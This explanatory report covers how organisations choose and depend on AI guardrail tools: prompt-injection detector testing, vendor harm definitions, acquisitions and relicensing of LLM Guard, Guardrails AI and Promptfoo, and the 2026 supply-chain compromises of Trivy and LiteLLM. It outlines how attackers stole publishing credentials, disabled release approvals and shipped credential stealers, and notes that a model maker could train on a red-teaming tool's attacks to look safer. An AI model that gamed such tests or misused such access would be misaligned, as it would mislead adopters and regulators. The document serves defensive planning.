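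The bank can't detect such a difference with a small test. Among 1,000 harmless messages, it would expect five false alarms at the lower rate and ten at the higher one, and chance could easily produce either number at either rate. With 10,000 messages it would expect 50 or 100, which is a clear enough difference. It can run the new detector without letting it block anything and review only the messages it flags, rather than all 10,000. But a stricter limit that removes false alarms also lets more attacks through, so the bank also needs to test against a collection of known attacks, and it has to repeat both tests for every detector.

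Suppose the $40,000 move saves the bank half a day a week that it would otherwise spend maintaining its own fork, or $20,800 a year. At a 10% discount rate, those savings are worth about $51,700 over three years, so the bank should move even if the new detectors are no better. Over two years they are worth only about $36,100, so the bank should stay unless the new detectors catch more. They may well catch more, since PIGuard caught far more injections than LLM Guard in the BELLS-O tests.

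Ben recommends a gateway, a service on the network between the application and the model, which is what Grepture sells. The developer changes one address, and the gateway checks everything that passes through it, including requests from agents that nobody remembered to connect to a scanner. This is an advantage over a library, which runs only where the code calls it. Ben's speed argument is less convincing because it compares a few milliseconds for simple pattern checks at a gateway with 100 milliseconds to five seconds for LLM Guard's detection models, which do a different job. BELLS-O also measured only about 20 milliseconds for LLM Guard. The thresholds still need retuning with a gateway. The bank can easily change the address back later, but by then its policies and audit records may be in the gateway.

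### Whose definition of harm

Adopters of a detection model also take on its maker's definition of what is harmful. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to a written policy. It is not given the policy and learns only the pattern in the labels, so changing the definition means collecting new examples and training again. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls such models "prebaked" and names Llama Guard and ShieldGemma among them.

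A vendor's categories can spread through an adopter's systems without anyone planning it. The bank counts messages by category in its logs, gives its managers a monthly chart, and uses the same labels in its rules for calling in a human. If the next detector combines two categories or moves the line between threats and insults, the bank has to change all of these. The old categories may not have suited the bank in the first place. A request for share tips is harmless on most websites, but a bank may not be allowed to answer it.

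OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an alternative, in two sizes and under Apache 2.0. The adopter gives the model a written policy and a message to check, and the model returns a decision and its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum can change its definition by editing the policy. The guide recommends including definitions, criteria and borderline examples, and says policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked better in early tests. Adding more policies to the same request makes the model somewhat less accurate.

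The flexibility can come with lower accuracy, slower classification and higher running costs. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to classify each message correctly under several policies at once. The larger released model did this for 46.3% of messages, the smaller one for 43.6% and OpenAI's internal tool for 52.2%. The test is strict because one mistake on any policy counts as a failure, and the released models did as well as the internal tool on an older public dataset. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that its internal version examines.

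A written policy is much easier to move to another tool than a trained classifier's categories. The bank owns the text and can give it to any model that can follow it. The bank would still have to test the result, because two models can apply the same sentence differently, and people tend to adjust a policy's wording until the particular model they are using applies it correctly.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued that any safety standard reflects the values of the organisation that makes it. If the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, he told VentureBeat, "we risk institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". Nolan (2025) repeats the remark in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* and adds that OpenAI may have wanted to win over businesses that preferred Anthropic for its reputation for safety. OpenAI's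 launch announcement had quoted the technology chief of ROOST, a safety organisation that helped test the models, as saying that they let adopters bring their own definitions of harm.

This design partly answers Thickstun's objection, which applies more to Llama Guard, whose categories come with the model, than to a model that works from the adopter's own text. But no policy covers every case, and where the bank's wording is vague, OpenAI's training will determine how the model classifies a message. The bank could measure this effect by giving the same policy to models from two developers and reading the messages on which they disagree. Many adopters will also start from OpenAI's sample policies and change little.

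### What makes leaving cheaper

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail addresses the problem in code. Each detection model expects its input in a particular form and returns its result in another, so trying five of them normally means writing five connections. As *Introducing any-guardrail* explains, the library handles these differences, so a developer can switch detectors by changing a name. Mozilla.ai built it for experiments and started with open models, planning to add closed services later. Mozilla.ai also acknowledges that a detector's categories may not match a company's needs, which a common interface can't fix. In the invented budget, any-guardrail would save some of the ten days for connecting replacements but none of the 15 for thresholds. It may be more useful for estimating G, because it lets the bank compare detectors with little work before committing to one.

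In May 2026, NVIDIA made NeMo Guardrails less dependent on LangChain, a library that connects programs to language models. Many customers had asked for this, according to the release notes on GitPedia. Since version 0.22, NeMo Guardrails has connected directly to any model service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. NVIDIA's *Migrating to 0.22* says most configurations work unchanged, but some need rewriting, and adopters who connect to Anthropic's or Cohere's own interfaces still need LangChain. NVIDIA also published interfaces that let developers add another framework. These changes make it easier to switch the model behind a guardrail or to drop LangChain, but not to leave NeMo Guardrails, since the Colang flows stay as they were. They may even lead more adopters to stay, which would fit Zhu and Zhou's finding that a vendor can benefit from giving customers more freedom.

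An open format makes custom rules portable only if another product can run them. Many products accept Sigma rules. Cisco's Quarry rules are also open, but a bank that writes 200 of them can't use them elsewhere until another vendor supports the format. Farrell and Klemperer would expect the largest vendors to be the least keen on compatibility, because it removes the advantage of having the most customers. Adopters should therefore check which other products can read a format today and give little weight to promises of future support.

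The cheapest protection is probably to keep the messages and attacks from the adopter's own tests, with the correct decision for each, in ordinary files outside any vendor's product. The bank should first remove customers' personal details. It should also save the detector's raw scores and final decisions, so that it can try a new threshold without rerunning the detector. With this collection, retuning might take three days instead of 15. At $800 a day, that alone would cut the cost of leaving from $40,000 to $30,400. The collection would be equally useful for checking whether an update has made the current tool worse.

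## What happens when the owner sells, archives or relicenses a project

Adopters of a working guardrail have little reason to think about who owns it until the owner sells it, stops maintaining it or changes its license terms. Owners have wide legal power to do all three, but it applies almost entirely to future versions.

### What the owner can change

LLM Guard has a typical licence, MIT. The text, reproduced in DepScope's *LLM Guard*, lets anyone with a copy use, modify, publish, distribute and sell the software, provided that further copies include the copyright notice and the licence. It has no end date. It also provides the software "as is", so Protect AI, the copyright holder, never owed anyone a bug fix. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Ecosyste.ms lists for Guardrails AI's framework, explicitly grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence. MIT doesn't use those words, but people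 generally read it the same way.

A bank that has downloaded LLM Guard can keep using, changing and sharing that version. The owner can release the next version under stricter terms or never release one. The owner can also delete the repository, but anyone with a copy may publish the code again.

The owner also keeps the name. Open-source licences generally don't include trademark rights, so a fork usually needs a name of its own. Installing "llm-guard" from PyPI fetches whatever the owner's account last published there, and nobody else can publish an update under that name. Adopters who haven't heard of a fork will keep installing the original, however good the fork is.

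The owner can also change or close its hosted services, subject to any contract with the customer. Adopters may more easily overlook their dependence on model downloads. LLM Guard normally fetches its detection models from Hugging Face the first time a machine needs them. If the owner removed those files, the bank's existing machines could still use their saved copies, but a newly installed one would have no detector. The bank should therefore store the weights along with the code.

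### How contributor agreements make relicensing possible

Programmers, or their employers, own the copyright in the code they write. If 60 outsiders contribute to a project without signing anything, the project's owner has only the rights to their code that the project's licence gives everyone.

Under a copyleft licence, this prevents the owner from relicensing alone, because modified versions must stay under the same licence. The owner would need permission from all 60 contributors and would have to replace the code of any who refused or could not be found.

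A contributor licence agreement removes this obstacle. Contributors usually keep their copyright but give the owner broad rights to their work, often including the right to offer it under other licences. The owner can then sell a closed version, while everyone else still has to follow the copyleft terms. HashiCorp used such an agreement for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers. Terraform's licence required modified files to stay under the same terms, but in August 2023 HashiCorp moved future versions to a licence that restricts competitors.

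Permissive licences make the agreement much less important. MIT lets anyone, including the owner, put the code into a closed product. Outsiders had written much of the code for Redis, a popular database, but they had contributed it under a permissive licence, so the company behind it was able to move to more restrictive terms in March 2024. Most open AI security tools use MIT or Apache 2.0, so their owners could do the same. Rivals can also build their own closed product on the last open version.

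A contributor agreement can also confirm that contributors had the right to give their code away, which protects adopters if a contributor's employer later claims it. Having an agreement is therefore not a sign of bad intentions by itself. Adopters can judge how easily a project could change its terms by reading the licence and the agreement together. Copyleft code with no agreement is the hardest to relicense. However, an owner that accepts no outside code, as with Snyk's scanner, doesn't need an agreement because it already holds the rights to all new code.

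### LLM Guard: two sales and an archive notice

The makers of LLM Guard planned early on to sell a service. Oleksandr Yaremchuk, one of its creators, said in Help Net Security's *LLM Guard* that they wanted the tool to become the market's preferred open-source security toolkit and that a cloud version would follow within a month.

Protect AI (2024) announced on 31 January 2024 that it had bought Laiyer AI, Yaremchuk's company, and would offer a commercial version with more features. Its president, Daryan Dehghanpisheh, said in VentureBeat's *Protect AI expands efforts to secure LLMs with open source acquisition* that the company remained committed to keeping the core technology open source. Security Boulevard's *Protect AI Acquires Laiyer AI to Better Secure AI Models* (2024) reports his assurance that outsiders could keep contributing to the free version. These assurances had some credibility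 because Protect AI already ran ModelScan as an open project and had just launched Guardian, a paid product based on it. In May 2024 the project's front page, Protect AI's *LLM Guard*, still described the developers as "constantly improving and updating the repository".

LLM Guard's last release, version 0.3.16, came out in May 2025. On 22 July 2025, Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI and said it would build the technology into Prisma AIRS, its commercial AI security platform (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). The announcement does not mention LLM Guard or open source. The repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. According to Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a notice there says that the project is no longer developed or maintained. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* adds that the notice also covers the detection models on Hugging Face.

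Dehghanpisheh's main promise has held in a narrow sense, because the code is still open source. But adopters lost maintenance, and Dehghanpisheh had not said how long that would last. The wording of such promises matters because a company can keep a project open at no cost by leaving it alone, while updating it takes staff.

The sale also changed the owner's incentives. Protect AI could hope that free users would buy its paid version. Palo Alto Networks already had tens of thousands of customers to sell to, and its Prisma AIRS includes runtime protection, which LLM Guard provides for free. A well-maintained LLM Guard might have reduced Prisma AIRS sales. Ben attributes the archiving to changed priorities after the acquisition. That is consistent with this explanation, but neither comes from Palo Alto Networks.

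Adopters had some warning, since the last release came 14 months before the project was archived. An adopter that checked release dates every quarter would have noticed by the end of 2025 that releases had stopped, and would have had time to plan a replacement. Ben argues that archiving a project is at least more honest than letting it decay without an announcement.

Cankurt lists the archived version of LLM Guard as compatible with Python 3.10 to 3.12, and Python's developers plan to stop fixing security flaws in 3.12 in October 2028. After that, a bank would have to update LLM Guard for a newer version of Python or run it on an unsupported one. Flaws in the other libraries LLM Guard uses will probably cause problems much sooner.

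One developer had started a fork before LLM Guard was archived. PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* describes version 0.3.18, published as "llm-guardrails-maintained" from a personal GitHub account. The fork runs on Python 3.13 and 3.14. Its listed changes include updates for two known vulnerabilities in supporting libraries, several bug fixes and a new scanner for Agent Threat Rules. One of the vulnerabilities has a 2026 number, so it was disclosed after the last official release of LLM Guard.

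The fork shows that an outsider can keep the program running, but it's much less clear that one person can keep it effective. The listed improvements don't include a retrained detection model. The version described dates from June 2026 at the latest, so it isn't evidence that work on the fork continued after the archiving. A bank considering the fork should check the date of the newest release, find out who else can publish one, and read the changes since version 0.3.16.

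Most adopters will do better to replace LLM Guard. Ben recommends a private fork only for organisations that have the staff to maintain one and must run all their security software from source code they control. Ben sells a replacement, but the advice seems right for a permanent fork. A temporary fork makes sense for many more adopters. A bank, for example, may need to fix a serious flaw while it is still testing new detectors. Cankurt similarly thinks the archived version is acceptable for teams that already use it and need time to move.

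Cankurt recommends NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI as maintained alternatives for new projects. The advice dates from 25 October 2026, almost seven weeks after Harvey announced that it had bought Guardrails AI.

### Guardrails AI: a more independent tool and a departing team

Guardrails AI presented itself as a community project as well as a company. TMCnet (2024) reported in February that the company had raised $7.5 million and opened a hub with 50 validators, many from outside contributors. Its framework was open source, but adopters needed a key to install validators from the company's private registry. Some validators ran their models on the company's servers.

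Version 0.11.0 of the framework began to phase out both arrangements, with a final cut-off on 6 August 2026. In its migration guide, Guardrails AI told adopters to install validators as ordinary public packages, which need no key. PyPI already listed many of them in July, including one that looks for leaked passwords and keys. Adopters had to change each validator's import line, but the validators kept their registered names, so most other configuration could stay the same.

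Hosted models took more work to replace. Adopters could run the model inside their own application by changing one setting, or put it on their own server and give the validator the address. A small model that detects insults may run well on the machine the bank already has, but a larger one may need a graphics processor, which the bank would now have to pay for and keep running.

According to the guide, nothing would break immediately on upgrading, but the cut-off was a risk for anyone who hadn't read the guide. If a bank's software reinstalled its validators at every build and still used the private registry on 7 August, the next build would presumably fail. A validator still set to use the hosted servers would get no response, and the bank's settings would determine whether customers' messages went through unchecked.

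Adopters who made the changes can keep the tool more easily without its owner, because they can save the public packages, run every model themselves and install the validators without an account. Snyk's scanner became harder to keep without Snyk when it lost its local-only option.

Harvey announced its acquisition of Guardrails AI 34 days after the cut-off. Guardrails AI may have closed the services to prepare for the sale or just to stop paying for the servers. Harvey said the team would start work immediately on Harvey's own Applied AI projects, and its chief executive, Winston Weinberg, spoke of putting the team's know-how "underneath every agent we ship". In the announcement, Harvey cited the framework's downloads as evidence of the team's skill but didn't say who would maintain the framework, review outside contributions or publish new versions.

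Harvey has less reason than Palo Alto Networks to want the free tool gone, because it sells agents to law firms and doesn't sell a competing guardrail. But free users at banks and hospitals are unlikely to become its customers. If Harvey uses the framework in its products, it will need to fix the bugs that affect them. It has little reason to have its engineers work on a validator that only hospitals use, and the Apache licence lets it keep its improvements private.

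Other purchases in the same period give some grounds for concern. Ben reports that Helicone, a tool for logging model calls, went into maintenance mode after its acquisition and that Humanloop, which helped developers manage prompts, shut down after joining Anthropic. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a product may stop improving when its buyer mainly wants the team, and that adopters should plan for this.

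Less than three months have passed since the sale, which is too soon to say that Harvey has neglected the project. Existing adopters don't need to leave yet. They should save the packages and models they use and decide in advance what would make them move, such as six months without a release or a serious vulnerability that goes unfixed for 30 days.

### Promptfoo: a testing tool owned by a model maker

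When OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, the founders made more specific promises than Harvey had. They said the program would stay under the MIT licence and keep supporting other companies' models. The second promise is particularly important because many adopters use Promptfoo to compare models from several suppliers.

So far, there is little evidence that OpenAI has made Promptfoo favour its own models. Seven months after the sale was announced, Promptfoo still let adopters generate and grade attacks with another company's model or their own, according to its documentation. It looks for OpenAI credentials first by default, but this is weak evidence of favouritism because OpenAI's models were already a common default in Promptfoo before the sale.

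A gradual loss of quality would be harder to notice than a broken promise. OpenAI could keep a connector for every rival's model but update the connectors for its own models first. It could also assign its best researchers to attacks that matter to customers of Frontier, its agent platform. Neither would violate the licence or, strictly speaking, the founders' promise.

Suppose a bank is choosing between an OpenAI model and a rival's. It sends 1,000 attacks to each, and Promptfoo reports 30 successes against OpenAI's model and 50 against the other. OpenAI's model may be safer, but OpenAI's engineers may also have trained it on Promptfoo's attacks, in which case the result is weak evidence of how it handles other attacks. Any laboratory can train on the published attacks, but OpenAI is in a better position to use the ones that Promptfoo generates only on its own servers. The grader can also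 bias the comparison, because language models acting as judges can be too generous to answers that resemble their own.

The bank can check for some of this. It can have a model from a third company grade the same 2,000 responses, then read the ones on which the graders disagree. It can add a few hundred attacks of its own that it has never sent to Promptfoo. If OpenAI's lead disappears on those, the original comparison was probably misleading. The bank can also repeat the test with another tool, though a completely neutral one is hard to find. NVIDIA, which owns garak, publishes its own models, and Microsoft, which owns PyRIT, is a major investor in OpenAI.

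The conflict of interest is much less serious when a bank tests only its own chatbot. If an attack makes the chatbot reveal another customer's balance, the bank can see the problem in the response, whoever wrote the attack. Promptfoo could still miss problems, but that was also true when it was an independent company. A bank needs a second source of evidence if it uses the results to choose a supplier or to persuade a regulator that one model is safer than another.

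OpenAI's ownership also has advantages. As a small start-up, Promptfoo had to raise money every year or so. OpenAI can pay for more researchers and computing power, and it sees many kinds of attacks on its own products. If some of that knowledge goes into the free program, every adopter benefits, including those who use rival models.

Because the code is open, outsiders can check how the program sends its tests and whether it treats one company's models differently. They can't check the attacks and grades that come from Promptfoo's servers. If OpenAI dropped support for its rivals' models, anyone could fork the last MIT version, and companies such as Anthropic and Google would have a reason to help pay for the fork. That possibility gives OpenAI some incentive to keep the promise, though the incentive would be stronger if a fork could include the hosted tests.

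### Semgrep: a change of terms and a fork by rivals

Semgrep is a scanner that searches source code for dangerous patterns, such as a password written into a program. The company of the same name sells a larger platform built around it. Many other security vendors put the free scanner, and often Semgrep's rules, into competing products.

In December 2024, Semgrep renamed its free version Semgrep Community Edition and put the rules it maintains under a new licence that allows internal use but not use in competing products or hosted services. It also moved some features out of the free scanner, including identifiers that help users recognise the same finding across scans. The scanning engine stayed under the LGPL 2.1, a copyleft licence.

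Semgrep's reason was that competitors were selling its work. The profit lost to rivals who reuse the code is the term R in the earlier model of when a release pays. The complaint was reasonable, since writing and updating thousands of rules is expensive and a competitor that copies them can charge less. The previous terms already restricted selling the rules, so they weren't fully open source before the change. But removing features from the free engine also affected users who had never competed with Semgrep.

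In January 2025, more than ten security companies, including Aikido Security, Endor Labs, Jit and Orca Security, launched Opengrep, a fork of Semgrep. They presented it as a way to keep code scanning open to everyone. They also needed a scanner for their own products, and some of them competed directly with Semgrep. Their commercial motive probably benefits other users, because the companies will lose money if the scanner stops working.

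The Opengrep fork restored features that Semgrep had removed and kept the same rule format. Its developers released new versions through 2025 and added features such as better Windows support and the ability to track dangerous data between functions in the same file. The fork does not appear to have ruined Semgrep, which raised $100 million in February 2025.

A bank that scans only its own code could stay with the Community Edition and do without the missing features, use Semgrep's platform to get them back, or move to Opengrep. Its own rules would run in either scanner, so switching took little work. A vendor that sold Semgrep's rules inside its product was in a harder position. Opengrep's members could copy the engine but not the rules Semgrep wrote under the new licence, so they had to write new rules or find them elsewhere.

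Similarly, in 2005 Tenable announced that version 3 of Nessus, its program for checking computers on a network for known vulnerabilities, would be closed source. Renaud Deraison, who created Nessus, explained that outsiders had contributed almost nothing to the scanning engine for years, while competitors used the code to compete with Tenable. Version 2 remained open source, and other developers forked it into what became OpenVAS.

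OpenVAS survived, but maintaining it took continual work, because a scanner of this kind needs a new test for almost every vulnerability that researchers discover. The German company Greenbone, founded in 2008, took on much of the development and sells products based on the scanner, along with a paid feed of tests. A free feed also exists. Adopters who left Nessus to avoid depending on a vendor therefore ended up with another vendor, although the engine they were using was still open.

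### What studies of relicensing found

*The New Dynamics of Open Source* gives the best view of what happens to a project's contributors. Its author, Dawn Foster, works for CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project that measures the health of open-source communities. Foster identified who employed the contributors to three relicensed projects and their forks, and compared each company's share of the work.

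| Original project | Change of licence | Fork | Initial backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch (search engine) | January 2021 | OpenSearch | Amazon |
| Terraform (cloud set-up) | August 2023 | OpenTofu | Several companies, under the Linux Foundation |
| Redis (database) | March 2024 | Valkey | Several companies, under the Linux Foundation |

The forks, especially the two that began under the Linux Foundation, drew contributors from a wider range of organisations than the originals did. Amazon's employees did most of the early work on OpenSearch, so at first, adopters who switched to it replaced one dominant company with another.

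Valkey and OpenTofu both succeeded as forks, but they found their developers in different ways. Outsiders had written a large part of Redis, and many of them moved to Valkey, so it started with people who knew the code well. HashiCorp's employees had written most of Terraform, so OpenTofu needed new developers, who came largely from companies whose products relied on Terraform. A fork can evidently succeed without the original programmers if someone pays others to learn the code.

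Three cases can't show how often forks succeed. Foster chose projects whose relicensing had led to a prominent fork, so the sample excludes projects that nobody forked and forks that faded after a few months. All three projects were also far more widely used than any AI guardrail, and several large companies stood to lose money without them.

In *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024), Rachel Stephens of the analyst firm RedMonk compared revenue and company value before and after licence changes at a handful of listed companies, including MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp. She found no clear link between relicensing and better financial results. Relicensing may still have helped, because nobody knows how the companies would have done without it. If a company relicenses because competitors are taking its customers, it may prevent a decline, which would look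 like no effect in this comparison. The finding should still make a vendor hesitate, since relicensing is fairly likely to anger users and the extra revenue is uncertain.

Two of the relicensed projects later became open source again. Elastic added an open-source licence as an option in 2024, and Redis did the same in 2025. By then both forks were well established, and companies that had already moved had little reason to migrate again.

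### What makes a fork survive

The surviving forks all had backers that needed the software for their own business. Opengrep's members sell products that contain the scanner, Amazon sells OpenSearch as a service, and Greenbone's business depends on OpenVAS. Their engineers work on the code as part of their jobs, while the LLM Guard fork seems to depend on one person's willingness to continue.

A project's fork count on GitHub is almost useless for judging whether others could maintain it without its owner. Cankurt lists 468 forks for LLM Guard, and Ecosyste.ms listed 485 for Guardrails AI in December 2025. Most are probably copies that developers made to try a small change and then forgot. Adopters can learn more by counting the people who have published a release in the past six months and finding out who employs them.

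A fork also needs the parts that make the tool useful. Opengrep could start with a complete engine, and Valkey with a complete database. A fork of Snyk's scanner would lack most of the analysis. LLM Guard's code and weights are available, but its detectors will gradually miss more attacks unless someone keeps collecting new examples and retraining the detectors, which takes different skills from fixing a Python library.

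Compatibility matters because a fork has to win users before they choose another product. Opengrep reads Semgrep's rules, and Valkey began as a near-identical replacement for Redis. An adopter that can switch in an afternoon can try the fork and go back if it disappoints. If switching means rewriting its configuration, the fork has to compete with every other tool on the market.

Coordination is probably a bigger obstacle to a shared fork than money. In the earlier migration example, a bank spent $20,800 a year maintaining a private fork of LLM Guard. If 40 companies each did the same, they would spend $832,000 a year, mostly on identical repairs. That would pay four full-time engineers, at $200,000 each, to maintain one shared fork and retrain its models. But the companies may not know about each other, and each would prefer the others to pay. Coordination was easier for Semgrep's rivals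 because there were only about ten of them, they knew the market well and they all faced the same problem in the same month. LLM Guard's users are scattered across many industries, and most of them can replace the few scanners they use for less than it would cost to organise a fork.

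## When a security tool's own releases are compromised

An owner can also harm adopters unintentionally. If someone steals the credentials for one of the owner's publishing accounts, a bank that installs the next version of a guardrail may run code that the thief published under the tool's real name.

### From the source code to the adopter's machine

When an engineer at a vendor fixes a bug in a guardrail, they add the change to the source repository, usually on GitHub. An automated build system tests the code and packs it into an installable file. It then logs in to a package registry such as PyPI with the vendor's publishing credentials and uploads the file. Adopters' machines download it, often without anyone deciding to update, because many projects are set to install the newest version.

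In a vendor-owned project, the company controls the repository, the build jobs and the publishing credentials. Someone else owns the package registry, but it mostly checks who is uploading a file, not what the file does. Adopters control only the installation. They may read the source code, but most of them install the published package, which can differ from that source.

Security tools attract attackers because they need wide access. A scanner often runs inside the build system, where companies keep the credentials for publishing their own software. A guardrail processes customers' messages and may hold the key to a paid AI model. Security teams approve this access in advance and are unlikely to be suspicious when a scanner opens many files.

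### Trivy, March 2026

Trivy is a free tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Its owner, Aqua Security, also sells a commercial platform that includes it. Many teams run Trivy at every build through two helper programs on GitHub, trivy-action and setup-trivy.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's build jobs and obtained a powerful access token. Aqua Security disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that some of the old ones still worked. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the replacement took several days, during which the attackers could have used an old credential to steal the new ones.

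On 19 March, the attacker released a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 through Aqua's usual channels. The attacker also pointed 76 of trivy-action's 77 version labels, and all seven of setup-trivy's, to malicious code. An adopter that had used trivy-action 0.34.0 for weeks therefore got different code on its next build, under the same version number. The malicious code in these two helpers collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker, then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal.

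Aqua says its team contained the attack by about 20:38 UTC that evening, but according to the GitHub advisory, the exposure for trivy-action lasted until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attacker returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua brought in the incident-response firm Sygnia, deleted the malicious files, restricted its automated accounts and told adopters to replace any credentials the scanner could have reached. It couldn't warn them all directly, because it has no list of who uses the free version.

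### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, owned by a company of the same name, that lets an application reach many AI models through one interface. It can also run guardrails. Adopters often give it the keys to every model they pay for. In March 2026, LiteLLM's build system used Trivy to check for vulnerabilities.

Five days after the malicious Trivy release, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three causes: LiteLLM had not pinned its version of Trivy, all its build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived publishing credentials. The compromised scanner could therefore read the credentials, which the attackers used to publish the malicious versions.

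LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) presents this link cautiously, as something the company believes, and also mentions evidence that a maintainer's PyPI account may have been compromised. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states the link as fact. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that an outside researcher, Rami McCarthy, also connected LiteLLM's build pipeline to the Trivy attack. None of these accounts disputes the link, and the dates fit it well.

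LiteLLM reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, or 68,000 times in 40 minutes, yet PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 152 minutes, the normal rate gives about 258,000 installations, so a little under half would have picked up a malicious version. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations fetch whatever release is newest.

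Automated downloads may matter more in an attack than downloads by people, because build machines often hold valuable credentials. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, but its figures come from an AI-generated summary and are at best a rough guide. Trend Micro thinks the campaign did not specifically target AI systems and reached LiteLLM through its development tools.

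LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases for a week and hired Mandiant and Veria Labs to investigate. It also rebuilt its release pipeline with separate environments and short-lived credentials, and began signing its Docker images (ready-to-run packages of a program and everything it needs).

### LiteLLM again, October 2026

A second attack got past the new pipeline seven months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to one of its internal systems. The company noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

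An attacker used that key on 10 October to access a system that let AI agents propose code changes. LiteLLM had given the system an access token for this purpose, with full control of the company's GitHub repositories. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens, then tried to make the release system take its code from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked this at first, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off.

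A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier in the week, the company had relaxed that rule so that it could release fixes more often, which let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. LiteLLM later acknowledged that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0.

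The new version stole credentials and installed a backdoor. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the Docker labels "latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to malicious images, so adopters who chose the stable label were no safer.

| Release | Available from (UTC) | For about |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 3 hours |
| trivy-action, 76 of 77 labels | 19 March, 17:43 | 12 hours |
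| setup-trivy, all 7 labels | 19 March, 17:43 | 4 hours |
| Trivy Docker images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | 2.5 hours (PyPI) or 40 minutes (LiteLLM) |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 21 October, 11:39 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 Docker images | 21 October, 11:40 | 2 hours 40 minutes |

### What commercial ownership changed

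Both companies could pay people to respond. In October, LiteLLM froze the malicious PyPI release less than half an hour after learning of it. The Docker images took almost an hour longer, because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the employees with access to them.

Money was less useful for prevention. Between the two attacks, LiteLLM hired a director of security, and Dholakia and Jaffer, in *August Townhall Updates*, reported 79 security fixes in one month. But the October attack began with a key the company already knew it had exposed. Aqua also knew about the first intrusion 18 days before the malicious release. Cancelling every exposed credential at once would probably have stopped both attacks, and it requires careful record-keeping more than a large security budget.

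Central control made each theft more damaging. One token gave access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. At Aqua, the attacker tried to use the same compromised service account to plant malicious code in two of the company's other open-source tools. An adopter that uses three scanners from one vendor therefore cannot assume their risks are independent.

Paying customers had better protection in these cases. Aqua says it builds its commercial product in a separate system and adopts new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review, so version 0.69.4 never entered the product. LiteLLM's private enterprise release escaped the October attack. Delaying new code for review is a sensible way to protect customers, but users of the free version then run that code first and are more likely to install a malicious release before anyone has found it.

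LiteLLM has since opened a private registry that will get fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the public does. The company argues that AI agents can quickly turn a published fix into an attack on anyone who hasn't installed it. That is a reasonable concern, but adopters outside the registry will wait longer for those fixes without knowing it.

Community-run projects have been compromised too. In 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. One volunteer had maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful code for more than two years, gained the right to publish releases and then inserted the backdoor. Freund found it while investigating slow logins, before most systems had installed the compromised release. A company with several paid maintainers would be harder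 to wear down than a single volunteer, though attackers could still steal its credentials.

Archiving a tool's repository makes it read-only but doesn't cancel the right to publish under the project's name on PyPI. Someone who stole the publishing credentials for an archived tool like LLM Guard could still release a new version, and fewer people would be watching for one.

### Which defences would have worked

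The table shows whether each measure would have protected adopters from the malicious releases.

| Measure | Trivy, March | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Yes for Trivy itself; for the helpers, only with an exact commit | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting three days before installing | Yes for Trivy itself; not for moved labels | Yes | Yes |
| Signed releases | No | Probably, if adopters checked and the signing key was safe | No |
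| Build provenance | Perhaps | Probably, if adopters checked | Perhaps |
| Least privilege | Would have limited what adopters lost | Yes | Probably |
| Independent approval of releases | Probably | Only if nobody could upload without it | Yes, if the owner's account couldn't remove it |

Pinning the version is the easiest of these for an adopter. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe in March because it listed exact versions of the packages it needed. But a version number wasn't enough for adopters of trivy-action, who needed to name the exact commit. A commit's identifier is a fingerprint of one particular state of the code, so nobody can move it to different code. PyPI similarly recommends lock files that record a fingerprint for each package.

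Pinning a tool to a specific commit can still fail if the tool fetches other code. Some adopters had pinned trivy-action to a commit from before 9 April 2025. Their copy was safe, but it fetched setup-trivy by tag and so ran the malicious version.

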